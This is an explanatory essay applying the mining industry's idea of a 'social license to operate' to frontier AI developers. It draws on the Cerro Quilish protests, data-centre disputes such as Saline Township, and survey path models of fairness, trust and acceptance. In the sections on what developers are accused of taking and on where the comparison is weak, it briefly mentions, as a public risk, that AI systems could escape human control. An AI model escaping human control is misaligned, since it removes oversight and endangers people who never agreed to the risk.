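# Public legitimacy and the social license of frontier AI developers

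## What a social license is

A social license is the continuing public acceptance that a company needs in addition to its legal permits. The term comes from mining, where neighbors have stopped projects that had every permit they needed. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now also face the question of whether the public will accept them. A gold project in northern Peru clearly illustrates the term.

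On July 16, 2004, Peru's Ministry of Energy and Mines authorized Minera Yanacocha to explore for gold on Cerro Quilish, a mountain near the city of Cajamarca. The company already ran South America's largest gold mine in the area. The American company Newmont owned 51.35 percent of Yanacocha, the Peruvian company Buenaventura owned 43.65 percent, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for investing in private firms, owned 5 percent. According to *Ayuda Memoria Caso Quilish*, a memo from the office of Peruvian congressman Luis Guerrero, the permit was valid because the ministry had notified the provincial municipality and the regional government, and neither objected in time. An NGO's appeal against the permit was still pending.

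On September 2, local farmers marched toward the company's camp. *Peru*, an article by the campaign group World Rainforest Movement, puts their number at about 3,000. Clashes with the police over two days put seven farmers and five officers in hospital. Protesters blocked the roads, and the company cut back its operations and flew essential staff in by helicopter. After a regional strike on September 15, the ministry suspended the permit on September 17.

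In November Yanacocha went further and used full-page newspaper advertisements to ask the government to revoke the company's own permit. In the text, which Kozak quoted in *Newmont's Yanacocha Gives Up On Peru's Quilish* (2004), the company admitted that it had not "heard the valid demands and concerns" of people in Cajamarca. It shelved 3.7 million ounces of gold that it had planned to start mining in 2008. The existing mine kept working, so the headline of Bretton Woods Project's *IFC-funded goldmine shut down by local protest* (2004) overstates the outcome. Newmont's economic contribution was not enough to save the expansion. Global Greengrants Fund's *Peru* (2004) points out that city officials opposed it even though Newmont counted 8,000 local jobs and expected to pay $70 million in taxes that year.

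Yanacocha lacked a social license on Quilish. A social license is the continuing, informal acceptance of a company or industry by people who can make its work harder or stop it. "Continuing" means that people can take their acceptance back, as people in Cajamarca did after living with the mine since 1993. "Informal" means that no office issues it. *Lessons Learned from Measuring and Monitoring the Social License to Operate* (Thomson, 2013) quotes a remark that nobody gets a social license by applying to a ministry or paying a fee. The definition covers only people with some power over the work, because a community that rejects a project but cannot obstruct it may change nothing. Silence is poor evidence of acceptance, since people may keep quiet because they are content or because they see no point in protesting.

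A legitimacy crisis is a rapid loss of acceptance that threatens a company's or an industry's freedom to operate. Yanacocha had one in September 2004.

### Where the term came from

Jim Cooney, then director of international and public affairs at the Canadian gold company Placer Dome, used the phrase "social license" at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. *The social license to operate* (Thomson, 2019) summarizes his point as being that a mining company needs both a legal license from the government and an unwritten one that local communities can grant or withhold, and that a project without the unwritten license risks conflict and delays. The phrase came up two months later at a World Bank meeting on mines and communities in Quito, Ecuador, where people from industry, civil society and the communities liked it.

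Placer Dome had recently faced the problem. In 1996, waste from a mine it partly owned in the Philippines poured into a river. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) adds a more general reason for Cooney's interest. Mining companies were moving into countries where they might not be welcome. Relations between a mine and the nearest village had once gone unnoticed elsewhere, but better communications now let a village damage a company's finances and reputation.

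The phrase "social license" was in use by 1996. *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* (Vanclay, 2026) traces it to an American doctoral thesis about colleges from May of that year, a speech by a Shell director in June, and a newspaper report on the head of an Australian bank in August. All three used it as though the audience already knew it. Many papers credit Cooney with coining the phrase, but *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* (Cooney, 2017) places the concept's origin slightly later, inside the mining industry in the late 1990s. Between 1993 and 1995, a British inquiry into business success had already written of a company's "license to operate" in much the same sense. Its director told Vanclay that he got the idea from a former BP executive, who thought it was widely used in the extractive industries. The idea therefore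 probably circulated among oil and mining managers for some years before anyone printed it with the word "social". Vanclay could not establish who first said it.

In 2000, two industry consultants, Susan Joyce and Ian Thomson, gave the definition that later writers built on. They wrote that a mining project has a social license when people see it as having "the approval, the broad acceptance of society to conduct its activities" (given in full in Lunshof 2024, *Social license*). They added that this acceptance must begin with the local communities, however far beyond them it must also extend.

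Later definitions were less tied to mining. In 2011 Thomson and another consultant, Robert Boutilier, defined the social license as the level of approval that a project, an organization or a whole industry gets from its stakeholders, meaning the people and groups with an interest in what it does. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has a definition that extends to a company's products, services and business practices, according to a paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly. A definition that broad can apply to an AI company, though people disagree about whether the idea is still useful so far outside mining.

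### The four levels

Thomson and Boutilier proposed measuring social license on a scale, although the word "license" suggests that a company either has one or does not. In *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, they trace the scale to a study of how far people accepted a single mine, San Cristóbal in Bolivia, over 15 years.

Their model is a pyramid with four levels. At the bottom level, people withhold or withdraw the license. At the second, acceptance, they put up with the project. At the third, approval, they are glad to have it. At the top level, identification, they see the project as partly their own and feel that its successes and failures are also theirs.

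In the model, a company moves from one level to the next by gaining legitimacy, then credibility, then trust from the people around it. Legitimacy moves a project from rejection to acceptance. A company gains it by following the established norms of the place, both the written law and the unwritten local rules about whom to ask and how. Legitimacy here means that the people a company affects believe its power and conduct are rightful, whether or not a moral philosopher would agree. Credibility moves a project from acceptance to approval. A company has it when people believe what it tells them, usually because it has made definite promises and kept them. Trust, a willingness to be exposed to loss through what someone else does, moves people from approval to identification.

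A data center, a building full of computers that run AI models, could pass through the same stages. Residents withhold the license when they sue to block the data center. They accept it when they would prefer it elsewhere but don't fight it. The license reaches approval when the operator signs an agreement about noise and water, keeps it for some years, and the town then speaks up for a second building. It reaches identification when the town defends the data center as its own against attacks from outsiders.

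"We hope to build trust in Cajamarca," a Newmont spokesman said, as Griffin reported in *Newmont won't expand Yanacocha* (2004). Trust is the last step of the pyramid, and the company had not yet taken the first step on Quilish, since by its own account it had not listened to what people there were telling it.

### Law, politics and public acceptance

Stuart and colleagues distinguish the social license from the legal and political licenses that a company also needs. The legal license consists of the company's permits and its compliance with the law. The political license is the backing of governments, which support a project because it serves their development plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, counts political acceptance as part of the social license.

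Distinguishing social license, political backing and legal license makes the events in Cajamarca easier to follow. By September 2 the company had lost whatever social license it had on Quilish, but its legal license remained intact for another two weeks. In between, it lost political backing. The regional government had let the permit through without comment in July, but on September 14 its vice president promised the farmers to fight for the permit's annulment, and the next day the regional government held its own strike. The company then lost its legal license because it had already lost the other two.

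The legal part is different for an AI developer, which in most countries needs no permit to train a model. Its legal license mainly means obeying general laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, and a growing number of laws written for AI. It does need permits for a data center. A developer may have political backing from a national government that wants to lead in AI while a county is trying to keep its data centers out.

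### Fairness, confidence and the sense of being robbed

Four further terms describe what people may be judging when they give or refuse acceptance. All four refer to perceptions.

Procedural fairness is whether people think they were heard and treated properly when someone made a decision. Mines and Communities' *Cajamarca victory* (2004) includes a release in which groups in Cajamarca complained that the ministry settled matters in an office in Lima. The official procedure had included notice to two local governments but no consultation with the farmers on the mountain. An AI example would be a county board that signs a confidentiality agreement with a data center developer and votes before residents learn which company is coming.

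Distributional fairness is whether people think that benefits and burdens are fairly shared. It can exist without a fair process, and vice versa. According to the World Rainforest Movement, Cajamarca supplied about 10 percent of Peru's exports while 77.4 percent of its people lived in poverty. Someone living beside the mine could easily see that as unfair, although the figures don't show that the mine made anyone poor. In the AI case, a household's electricity bill might rise to pay for power lines that serve a data center, while the profits go to shareholders far away.

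Confidence in governance is the belief that laws and regulators can and will hold an industry to account. During the Quilish talks, Marco Arana, the priest who spoke for the farmers, asked for a study of the area's water under an independent international tender. His request suggests that the farmers did not have full confidence in the ministry's own checks. With AI, people have high confidence if they expect the authorities to find out and impose a penalty when a developer hides a serious accident, and little if they think the regulator would never hear of it or would not dare to act.

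Perceived expropriation is the belief that a company has taken something of value without consent or fair return. In law, expropriation ordinarily means a state taking an owner's property, but here a company does the taking, and what it takes may have no formal owner. According to Guerrero's office, the people of Cajamarca had come to see Quilish as a synonym for their dignity, not only as a store of water. The company denied that exploring there would pollute the water, and it may have been right, but the belief mattered to its social license either way. A novelist who discovers that a developer trained a model on her books without asking or paying her may feel the same way, and may still feel that way after a court rules that the training was lawful.

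The two parts of that definition, consent and return, correspond to procedural and distributive fairness. A company that pays people well but never asked for their consent has therefore addressed only half of their grievance.

### What AI developers stand accused of taking

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Meta and SpaceX's AI division also build large models, as do Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models trail the leaders by some months. The list changes as companies catch up or fall behind.

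The oldest complaint against frontier AI developers is about creative work and data. Language models are trained on enormous collections of text, and image and music generators on pictures and recordings. Writers, artists and programmers say that developers copied their work without permission and then sold products that compete with it. People who have never published anything make a similar complaint about their posts and photographs.

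Another complaint is that if a model does work employers used to pay people for, those people lose income while the developer and its customers gain. Calling this "taking" stretches the word somewhat, because people don't own their jobs the way a farmer owns a field. The word fits better for a translator who believes her own past translations helped train the system now replacing her.

The complaint about AI developers that most resembles complaints about mining concerns their use of electricity, water and land. A large data center can draw as much power as a city, many use water for cooling, and all occupy land that could have been used for something else. The people who live near a data center can oppose the developer, or the firm that builds for it, by blocking the road or voting out the local council.

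The last item on the list is a say over risks that everyone bears. Developers decide how capable a system to build and when to release it. They have themselves warned that such systems could help criminals build weapons or could escape human control. If either happened, it would harm people who never used the product or agreed to the risk. These people say they have lost a voice in the decision, and it isn't obvious that any payment could replace it.

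Developers contest much of this. They argue, for instance, that training models on published text is lawful, and that data centers bring tax revenue to the places that host them.

### Three concessions

A concession is something a company gives up or commits to in order to win or regain acceptance. Openness means publishing information about payments, conduct, products or risks, as when an oil company discloses what it paid each government or an AI developer releases the results of its safety tests. Benefit sharing gives money, jobs, services or ownership to those who bear the burdens of the company's work. Newmont, for example, built a medical post in the village of Choropampa, and an AI developer might pay authors for the use of their books. Independent oversight means letting a body the company does not control inspect it and report publicly. Arana wanted roughly this for the water of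 Quilish, and an AI developer would accept it by letting outside experts test a model and publish their findings without its approval.

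## Does an idea from mining fit AI developers?

Public acceptance can constrain an AI developer much as it constrains a mine. The comparison is weaker on power, because many people affected by AI have no way to obstruct the companies that build it.

Outside mining and oil, Vanclay also found the idea in discussions of Responsible Care, a safety program of the North American chemical industry. By 2022, writers were applying it to AI. Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022) argued in *Society won't trust A.I. until business earns that trust* that companies using AI need a legal license from government, an economic license from investors and a social license from everyone with a stake. Their main example was the COVID-19 contact-tracing app, which worked as intended but failed in the United States because people did not trust companies and governments with their data. Capasso and Umbrello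 (2023), in *Big Tech Corporations and AI*, then applied the mining literature to large technology companies that were moving into public services such as health care. By 2026, writers were also using the phrase about data centers. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes, in *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, described the communities that host them as "stakeholders with leverage".

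### How acceptance limits a developer

The argument for applying the idea to AI developers is that they, like mining companies, depend on things other people control, so public acceptance limits what they can do. A mine needs land, water, roads and permits, while an AI developer needs electricity, building sites, capital, skilled staff, customers and laws that leave it free to work. People who believe a company has taken something from them have a motive to refuse it these things, or to press those who can refuse. If enough of them act, the company has to pay more, change its plans or stop. A company that expects this may adjust in advance.

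The argument can fail because angry people may never organize, or because a company that is refused something may get it elsewhere. Public acceptance constrains a company more when what people withhold is harder to replace.

Glückler and Gutiérrez's *Social license to operate* describes a dispute over a planned mine near the Argentine town of Esquel. The provincial government refused to show residents the environmental impact assessment, saying it was "too technical" for them. In a 2003 referendum, 81 percent voted against the mine. The vote had no legal force, but mining stopped anyway, and the province then banned open-pit mines.

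Glückler and Gutiérrez also say that only the legal license is at issue when a government rejects a project on technical grounds and public discontent played no part. By the same reasoning, a regulator that blocks an AI model over a defect the public doesn't know about is not enforcing a social license.

### Who can withhold what

Seven groups control something that a frontier developer needs.

| Who | What they can withhold | What weakens their hold |
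|---|---|---|
| Host towns and counties | Zoning changes, building permits, local goodwill | State law limits their right to refuse, and the developer can sue or build elsewhere |
| Voters | Office, from politicians who side with developers | AI is one issue among many, and elections are far apart |
| Legislators | Favorable laws, subsidies, freedom from new duties | Many want the jobs, the tax revenue or a national lead in AI |
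| Courts | Rulings that a developer's conduct is lawful | Judges apply the law, whatever the public feels |
| Customers | Revenue | One person's cancellation costs little, and employers often choose the product |
| Staff | Scarce skills and inside knowledge | High pay, and colleagues who stay |
| Investors | Capital | Public anger matters to them mainly when it threatens returns |

Developers can sue as well as be sued by residents and authors. *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026) describes a suit against Saline Township, Michigan. In September 2025 the township's planning commission refused to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center, and the township board agreed, four to one. Two days later the builder, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, alleging "exclusionary zoning", an unreasonable ban on a lawful use of land. The township's insurer would cover only part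 of a long defense, and the clerk feared that homeowners would have to pay the rest. Within weeks the township settled for about $14 million in community benefits, more than ten times its annual budget, and limits on noise and water use. The site became a $16 billion data center for OpenAI and the software company Oracle.

The people of Saline did not accept the data center, but it was built anyway. State law determined how much effect their refusal had. The township's lawyers also warned that the builder might get around local zoning by working with the University of Michigan. But a town that loses may still make the next project harder to build. Tom's Hardware's *After a $16 billion Stargate AI data center was built* reports that at least 19 Michigan municipalities have since temporarily halted new data centers. Platformer cites an analysis in which opposition delayed or blocked at least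 75 projects across the United States in the first quarter of 2026.

Investors and staff can hurt a developer more directly than one town can, because training a large model requires enormous sums of money and specialists who are in short supply. They also gain the most if the company succeeds, so their support is a poor guide to what the public thinks, although it may weaken once public opposition looks likely to cost the company money. In *AI's four colliding crises*, Pandey (2026) listed political blows, financial turmoil, safety scares and leadership scandals as threats to the industry's rise, but the list doesn't show that one caused another.

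### Where the comparison is weak

A mine has to be where the ore is, whereas many places have the large site and high-voltage power lines that a data center needs. Related Digital had looked at four sites in Michigan. The host town is also a small and rather arbitrary part of the population that the model affects. Saline could bargain over noise and wells but had no say in what OpenAI would train there.

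Mining researchers also study whether whole nations accept mining, and have surveyed national publics about the industry in general. This partly addresses the problem that AI developers have no single host community. A nation's public can act on its opinion through a legislature, much as the Esquel dispute ended in a law that covered an entire province. A national social license makes good sense for the country where a developer has its headquarters and most of its computers.

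The idea of a social license makes less sense for harms and benefits that cross borders. A translator in Portugal may lose work to a model trained in Michigan, and a patient in Kenya may get useful medical advice from it, but neither can vote in the United States. Their own governments can restrict how companies sell or use the model at home, but can do little about its training or about a criminal who uses it in a third country. Mining scholars have not solved this problem either. *The Social Licence to Operate and the legitimacy of resource extraction* (Meesters, Wostyn and colleagues, 2020), a review of research published between 2018 and 2020, found that work on the social license generally leaves out people who live far from a site, even when its effects reach them.

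Many critics of AI also use it. A novelist may resent a developer for training on her books and still use its chatbot to plan a trip. National studies of mining are more helpful here than village studies, since nearly everyone who answers a national survey about mining also uses metal. The national studies suggest asking about use and acceptance separately.

The idea of a social license is harder to apply to risks that nobody can opt out of. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road from the Saline site, told Goldman that she had thought about selling her farm and moving, but nobody could move away from an AI system that escaped human control. If a national majority accepted that risk, the minority would bear it too. A social license also depends on people learning from experience, as those in Cajamarca did, but after a large enough AI disaster it would be too late to withdraw acceptance.

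Foreign competition poses a different problem. When Cajamarca refused a mine, the gold stayed in the mountain. If a country refuses to let a developer build a more capable system, a foreign rival may build it instead, and the people who refused would still face the risk. Supporters of the American industry use this argument to override local objections. The Trump administration sped up permits for large data centers to beat China, and a Related Digital spokesperson told Goldman of "a clear national imperative to keep us competitive". Looking at whole nations instead of local communities does not solve the problem, because a public that fears a rival may accept things it would otherwise reject. Mining has a milder version of the problem now that governments want lithium and other minerals for clean energy. The strength of the competition argument depends on whether the rival really would go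 ahead, and the companies that make the argument profit when people believe it.

*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), describes local protests against data centers and worldwide unease about frontier models as signs of the same failure of governance, in which a few companies make decisions for people who have no real influence over them. That is a fair account of the grievance, but the remedies are different. IHRB recommends enforceable agreements on local benefits for towns, and shared safety standards and independent audits for frontier models, so a town could get everything it asked for without any reduction in the danger from the models.

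### A tool for managing opposition

As discussed so far, the social license describes what limits a company. Critics of the idea are more concerned with how companies use it.

Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, trace the rise of the social license to a mining industry that feared for its survival. They reread *Breaking New Ground*, a 2002 report that portrayed mining companies as distrusted and under threat from opposition groups. In their account, the industry used the social license to respond to that opposition and keep projects viable. A company with this view focuses on the danger the community poses to the mine, while people in the community want to know how the mine will affect them and what development it will bring. Owen and Kemp conclude that companies must first reconcile their internal focus on risk with what outsiders expect of them.

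Meesters and colleagues write that, in practice, companies tend to deal with people who are local, vocal and well organized, and to pass over marginalized groups and outright opponents. Companies consult so that they can keep operating without major changes. The research has a similar gap. Scholars had analyzed at length how companies calm unrest but had mostly ignored the damage that caused it, and only two of the studies in the review related the license to how severe and how likely a project's expected impacts were.

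An AI company could easily do the same. It could fund a town's fire department, hold listening sessions and publish a set of principles, and then train and release exactly what it had planned. Safety language can also serve this purpose. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how leading AI companies use public statements about safety to establish their authority and legitimacy.

A company that manages opposition well gets quiet. Glückler and Gutiérrez describe three situations in which people stay silent without consenting:

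- **Fear.** Venezuela's government signed an oil contract with Chevron without consulting the affected communities, and nobody there demanded a say. The government had a record of using the police against dissent.
- **Ignorance.** An old iron mine at Sydvaranger in Norway reopened in 2009 without resistance. The company soon sought to double production and used chemicals that it had no approval for, and residents later said they had not known what reopening would involve.
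- **Dependence.** Several paper mills with poor environmental records met no opposition because they stood in company towns, where one employer supported nearly everyone.

Ignorance and dependence both have likely counterparts in AI. Few people can judge what a new model can do, and fewer know what a developer has found in its own tests. If schools and employers come to rely on two or three companies' models, complaints may fade because people cannot do without the product. Heavy use would then look like acceptance. Glückler and Gutiérrez admit that dependence is hard to classify, since people in a company town often expect little beyond jobs and do get them.

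They propose a stricter definition of a social license: a stable pattern of dealings between a company and a community, in which each side knows what it can legitimately expect of the other and can penalize the other for breaking the understanding. Saline's settlement has some of these features on paper, although the township agreed to it under threat of a lawsuit. A frontier developer and the general public have almost nothing like this.

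Defenders of the social license reply that it makes profit-seeking managers take ethics and communities seriously when they otherwise might not. In *The Social Licence to Operate*, Breakey (2023) also discusses the charge that industry uses the concept to "ethics wash" its operations. Some in industry complain instead that the idea gives activists arbitrary power over companies that obey the law. Breakey thinks all these views can be correct, depending on the context. Meesters and colleagues themselves report that citizens' groups can use the idea to force a political debate.

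The industry's complaint is good evidence for the defenders, because companies would have no reason to resent a tool that served only them. The critics are right that a company's claim to have a social license proves little, but their case does not refute the simpler claim that public refusal can stop a project, which Esquel and Cajamarca both support. One way to tell a license from a public relations exercise is to ask what the company would have to change if people said no.

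### Good behavior and accepted authority

AI developers put much of their safety effort into alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the right objectives and behave safely. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that success at this would not settle whether people accept the system's authority. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could set off a legitimacy crisis, because legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to the system believe that whoever chose its objectives had the right to do so.

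The argument begins with the claim that AI systems already govern people in a loose sense, by ranking what they read and sorting their job applications. People judge those who govern them partly by results, but they also ask who made the rules, whether they can understand the reasons and whether they can challenge a decision. A company can improve its results without having a better answer to any of these questions.

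Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organize, but the public still came to question why a handful of companies should control online speech. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about removing posts and gives reasons, much as a court does. Abiri thinks a body like that can make people accept how Meta uses its power but can't justify Meta having that power.

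Social media is an imperfect test, because many critics believed that the platforms were doing harm, so their anger may have been about results. The platforms also survived, which shows that a company can lose legitimacy and still be free to operate. The distinction is still sound, and it leads to a disagreement about what would win the public over. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He doubted that marketing would help but thought that delivering the promised benefits would. If Abiri is right, people would still question Anthropic's authority even if AI cured cancer.

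In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that frontier developers' social license is under strain even though they have become good at making models follow a "constitution", a document that sets out the values a model should act on. Frazier adds that no formal democratic process shaped those documents.

### Whether only elected governments can authorize this power

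Abiri proposes moving the important rules into institutions that people already regard as speaking for them, including legislatures and government agencies, but also city bodies and professional orders with public duties. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) go as far as proposing public ownership if investors turn away from the two companies. The founders of both companies said that they could be trusted to develop AI for humanity, but Schneier and Sanders say market incentives then turned the companies into guardians of investors' money.

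A stricter position holds that only an elected government can authorize power on this scale. The main argument for it is equality. An election gives each citizen one vote, while a social license gives people influence in proportion to what they can obstruct, so a county with a good power line has more influence than a million people who have nothing a developer needs. On this view, customers and investors have no standing to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf.

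Saline shows one difficulty with the position. An elected township board said no, while an elected governor courted data centers and an elected president sped up the permits, so it matters which government decides. People abroad can't vote for any of these governments. Frazier adds that many Americans think so little of Congress that they would reject any values it chose for AI models. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would choose three constitutions, and the federal government would buy only models that follow one of them. The council would have a say over how models behave, but it would not decide how capable a model may be or when a company may release it, and those decisions impose the largest risks.

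The strict position is too strong as a claim about what people will accept. Abiri cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which respondents saw policies as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even though the law guaranteed no rights and the courts were not independent. This held even for online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form. The position is better understood as a moral claim about who ought to hold such power. A government can meet that standard and still fail to win public acceptance, as Peru's elected government did when it issued the Quilish permit.

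## What mining surveys say predicts acceptance

Most research on why people accept mining relies on questionnaires. People who think the industry listens to them, shares its benefits fairly and answers to effective regulators tend to trust it more, and those who do tend to accept it. Researchers have found this pattern in Australia, China and Chile, although the most important factor differs between countries. It is much less certain that fair treatment causes acceptance.

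In *The paths to social licence to operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) surveyed residents of one Australian mining region more than once. They asked how much the mining operation had harmed the community's shared services and facilities, how good residents' contact with company staff had been, and whether the staff had treated them fairly. All three answers were related to acceptance of the mine through trust in the company. For example, residents who felt badly treated trusted the company less, and those who trusted it less were less willing to accept its mine.

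Later national surveys replaced questions about local contact with questions about procedural fairness, distributional fairness and confidence in governance. People who have never dealt with a mining company can answer these.

### How the path model works

A path model is a set of regression equations that describe how several things may affect one another. Regression finds the weights that best predict one answer from others. In its simplest form, the mining model has two equations:

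trust = a × procedural fairness + b × distributional fairness + c × confidence in governance + error

acceptance = d × trust + error

The letters a to d are coefficients, and "error" covers everything the equation leaves out. Researchers usually express each variable in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. Suppose a is 0.4 and two people give the same answers about distribution and governance. If one of them scores one standard deviation higher on procedural fairness, that person scores, on average, 0.4 standard deviations higher on trust.

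Procedural fairness does not appear in the second equation, but it affects acceptance by way of trust. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

acceptance = d × (a × procedural fairness + b × distributional fairness + c × confidence in governance) + error

The coefficient on procedural fairness is now a × d, which is its indirect effect. With invented values of 0.4 for a and 0.5 for d, the indirect effect is 0.2. The product is smaller than either coefficient because both are between 0 and 1.

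People may also accept a mine because the decision was fair, even if they trust the company no more than before. A fuller model therefore adds direct paths:

acceptance = d × trust + e × procedural fairness + f × distributional fairness + g × confidence in governance + error

The total effect of confidence in governance is then c × d + g, the indirect path plus the direct one.

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, surveyed Chileans and fitted a path model with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.48. The indirect effect of fairness or confidence in governance on acceptance, through trust, is the product of two of these coefficients, so it lies between about 0.04 (0.20 × 0.21) and 0.20 (0.41 × 0.48). Acceptance, measured on a five-point scale, had a standard deviation of 1.12 points. One standard deviation more of fairness or confidence would therefore go with 0.05 to 0.22 points more acceptance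 through trust. That is a modest gain, since a standard deviation of confidence in governance was more than a point on a five-point scale.

### Australia, China and Chile

The largest comparison, *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale* (Zhang, Moffat and colleagues, 2015), used surveys of 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile. Procedural fairness, distributional fairness and confidence in governance all predicted acceptance, both directly and through trust. People in all three countries rated the industry fairly low on these factors, and the weight of each factor varied by country.

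In Chile, confidence in governance was the strongest predictor of trust, and it also predicted acceptance directly. CSIRO measured it by asking whether governments, laws and regulations could make mining companies do the right thing. Chileans doubted that they could, with average answers of 2.45 on a five-point scale for both governments and laws. They gave the industry 3.00 out of 7 for listening to communities and respecting their opinions, and 3.26 for being ready to change its practices when communities objected.

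Yet average acceptance in Chile was 3.51 out of 5, above the midpoint. A path model can't explain this average because it deals with differences between people. It can show that Chileans with more confidence in their regulators are more accepting of mining, but the overall level of acceptance may depend on something nearly all Chileans share, such as the belief that mining creates jobs. They rated that statement 6.25 out of 7 on average.

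The Chilean survey also came close to measuring perceived expropriation, though the model did not include it. Respondents strongly agreed (6.50 out of 7) that Chilean companies should be the ones to exploit Chile's minerals, and agreed less strongly (5.49) that foreign companies bring knowledge and resources the industry needs. CSIRO thought the preference for Chilean companies probably had to do with Codelco, the state-owned mining company. Respondents also agreed (6.17) that mining companies should have the consent of local communities before starting a project. Someone could hold all these views and still accept mining in general.

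CSIRO's *Chinese attitudes towards mining* emphasizes distributional fairness. Chinese respondents trusted and accepted the industry more when they thought its benefits were shared equitably. In Australia, procedural fairness has been the strongest predictor of trust.

Comparing the countries requires some caution. A standardized coefficient is the ordinary slope multiplied by the predictor's spread and divided by the outcome's spread. If nearly everyone in one country distrusts the regulator, confidence in governance will vary little there, and its standardized coefficient will be small even if a real change in confidence would greatly affect acceptance. Translation can also change what a question about "fairness" means. The differences are good evidence that one country's ranking may not hold in another, but weak evidence about what any one public cares about most.

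### Ten years of Australian answers

CSIRO repeated the Australian survey in 2017 and 2024. *Australian attitudes toward mining* (Moffat, McCrea and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 6,448 responses from the latest round. Of these, 5,724 came from a research panel that matched the population by age and gender, and the rest came from people who answered an open call.

Procedural fairness was again the strongest predictor of trust, followed by confidence in governance. Confidence that local mining communities could hold companies to account and influence policy came third, though it had not mattered in earlier rounds. Distributional fairness came last. People who thought mining did more environmental damage trusted the industry less.

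Average trust rose from 2.8 out of 5 in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Acceptance also rose, as did all but one of the fairness ratings. The averages below are on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mining industry listens to and respects community opinions | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| The industry is prepared to change its practices in response to concerns | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
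| Australians have opportunities to participate in decisions about mining | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Australia receives a fair share of tax from mining | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Australians came to think that the mining industry listened to them more, but not that they had more say in its decisions. If the causal relationships in the model are correct, feeling heard may build trust even when people gain no new power over decisions. That would suit a company that wants to consult people without giving anything up, and it would support critics who say companies use the social license to manage opposition.

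The rise in trust fits the model, but other things changed during those years. Mining kept the economy going during the COVID-19 pandemic, and people came to see minerals such as lithium as necessary for clean energy. Moffat and colleagues found that the industry's perceived economic contribution and knowledge of energy minerals predicted acceptance independently of trust. The researchers also dropped oil and gas from the definition of mining in the 2024 questionnaire. They gave 325 people the old definition and found no significant difference in their answers, so the new wording probably doesn't explain the rise.

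### Fair treatment or useful results

A simpler explanation is that people weigh what an industry gives them against the harm it does them. The surveys provide considerable evidence for this. In Australia in 2024, the belief that mining's benefits outweighed its harms was a strong predictor of acceptance, alongside trust.

CSIRO tested benefits and harms on their own in Chile, in a regression without fairness, governance or trust. These are the standardized coefficients for acceptance:

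| Perceived benefit or harm | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Jobs and benefits to communities | 0.19 |
| Better regional infrastructure | 0.15 |
| Economic benefit to the average Chilean | 0.06 |
| Economic benefit to the respondent's own family | 0.04 |
| Higher cost of living | 0.04 |
| Damage to agriculture | −0.09 |
| Damage to the environment | −0.12 |

Chileans who thought mining helped communities and regions were more accepting of it. Acceptance had no statistically detectable link to whether people thought mining had enriched their own family or raised the cost of living. People in mining areas complained that the industry had made life more expensive, and they rated both its benefits and its harms higher than other Chileans did, but their average acceptance was about the same.

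We can't tell whether benefits or fairness matter more by comparing these coefficients with those of the path model, because each of the two Chilean models leaves out what the other includes. Someone who thinks that mining creates jobs may also think that it shares its benefits fairly, so the coefficient for whichever belief is in the model may include the effect of the other.

McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018), in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, surveyed 1,221 people in regional Australia about an imaginary mine and put perceived benefits and perceptions of governance into one model. Perceived benefits were generally more important, because they were related to more of the other attitudes in the model. But when the researchers randomly varied what people read about the mine, information about governance and engagement increased acceptance, while information about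 economic benefits did not directly increase it.

Perhaps people already knew that mines bring jobs, so they learned little from another letter about them. Or perhaps people who like mining for other reasons tend to credit it with more benefits, so raising people's estimate of the benefits would not make them like mining more. Either way, the strongest predictor in a survey may not be the best thing for a company to change.

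Harm and governance may also work together. Zhang and Moffat (2015), in *A balancing act*, found in a nationally representative Australian sample of 2,590 that the link between environmental damage and acceptance depended on confidence in governance. Statisticians call this moderation, and write it by adding a product to the equation:

acceptance = h × environmental damage + j × confidence in governance + k × (environmental damage × confidence in governance) + error

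If k is zero, damage has the same effect on acceptance whatever people think of the regulator. If k is positive and h is negative, damage reduces acceptance less among people who are confident that someone will hold the industry to account. In Chile, CSIRO found the highest acceptance among people who saw little damage and had high confidence in governance, and the lowest among those who saw much damage and had little confidence. That pattern fits moderation, but it would also appear if the effects of damage and confidence just added together.

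### Why these surveys can't establish cause

In the equations, fairness is a cause of trust and trust is a cause of acceptance, but the direction of causation is an assumption. A woman whose husband drives a truck at the mine may accept the mine because his wages pay their mortgage, and then conclude that the company must be decent and the regulator competent. When a model has only two variables, both in standard deviations, the slope for predicting acceptance from trust is the same as the slope for predicting trust from acceptance, so it can't show which one causes the other.

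The national surveys also asked about fairness, trust and acceptance in the same questionnaire. Someone who is annoyed with mining that day, or who tends to agree with any statement, will give similar answers throughout, which makes the links between them look stronger than they are. Moffat and Zhang's longitudinal design is better here because a second-round answer can't have caused a first-round one, though a lasting attitude could still have shaped both.

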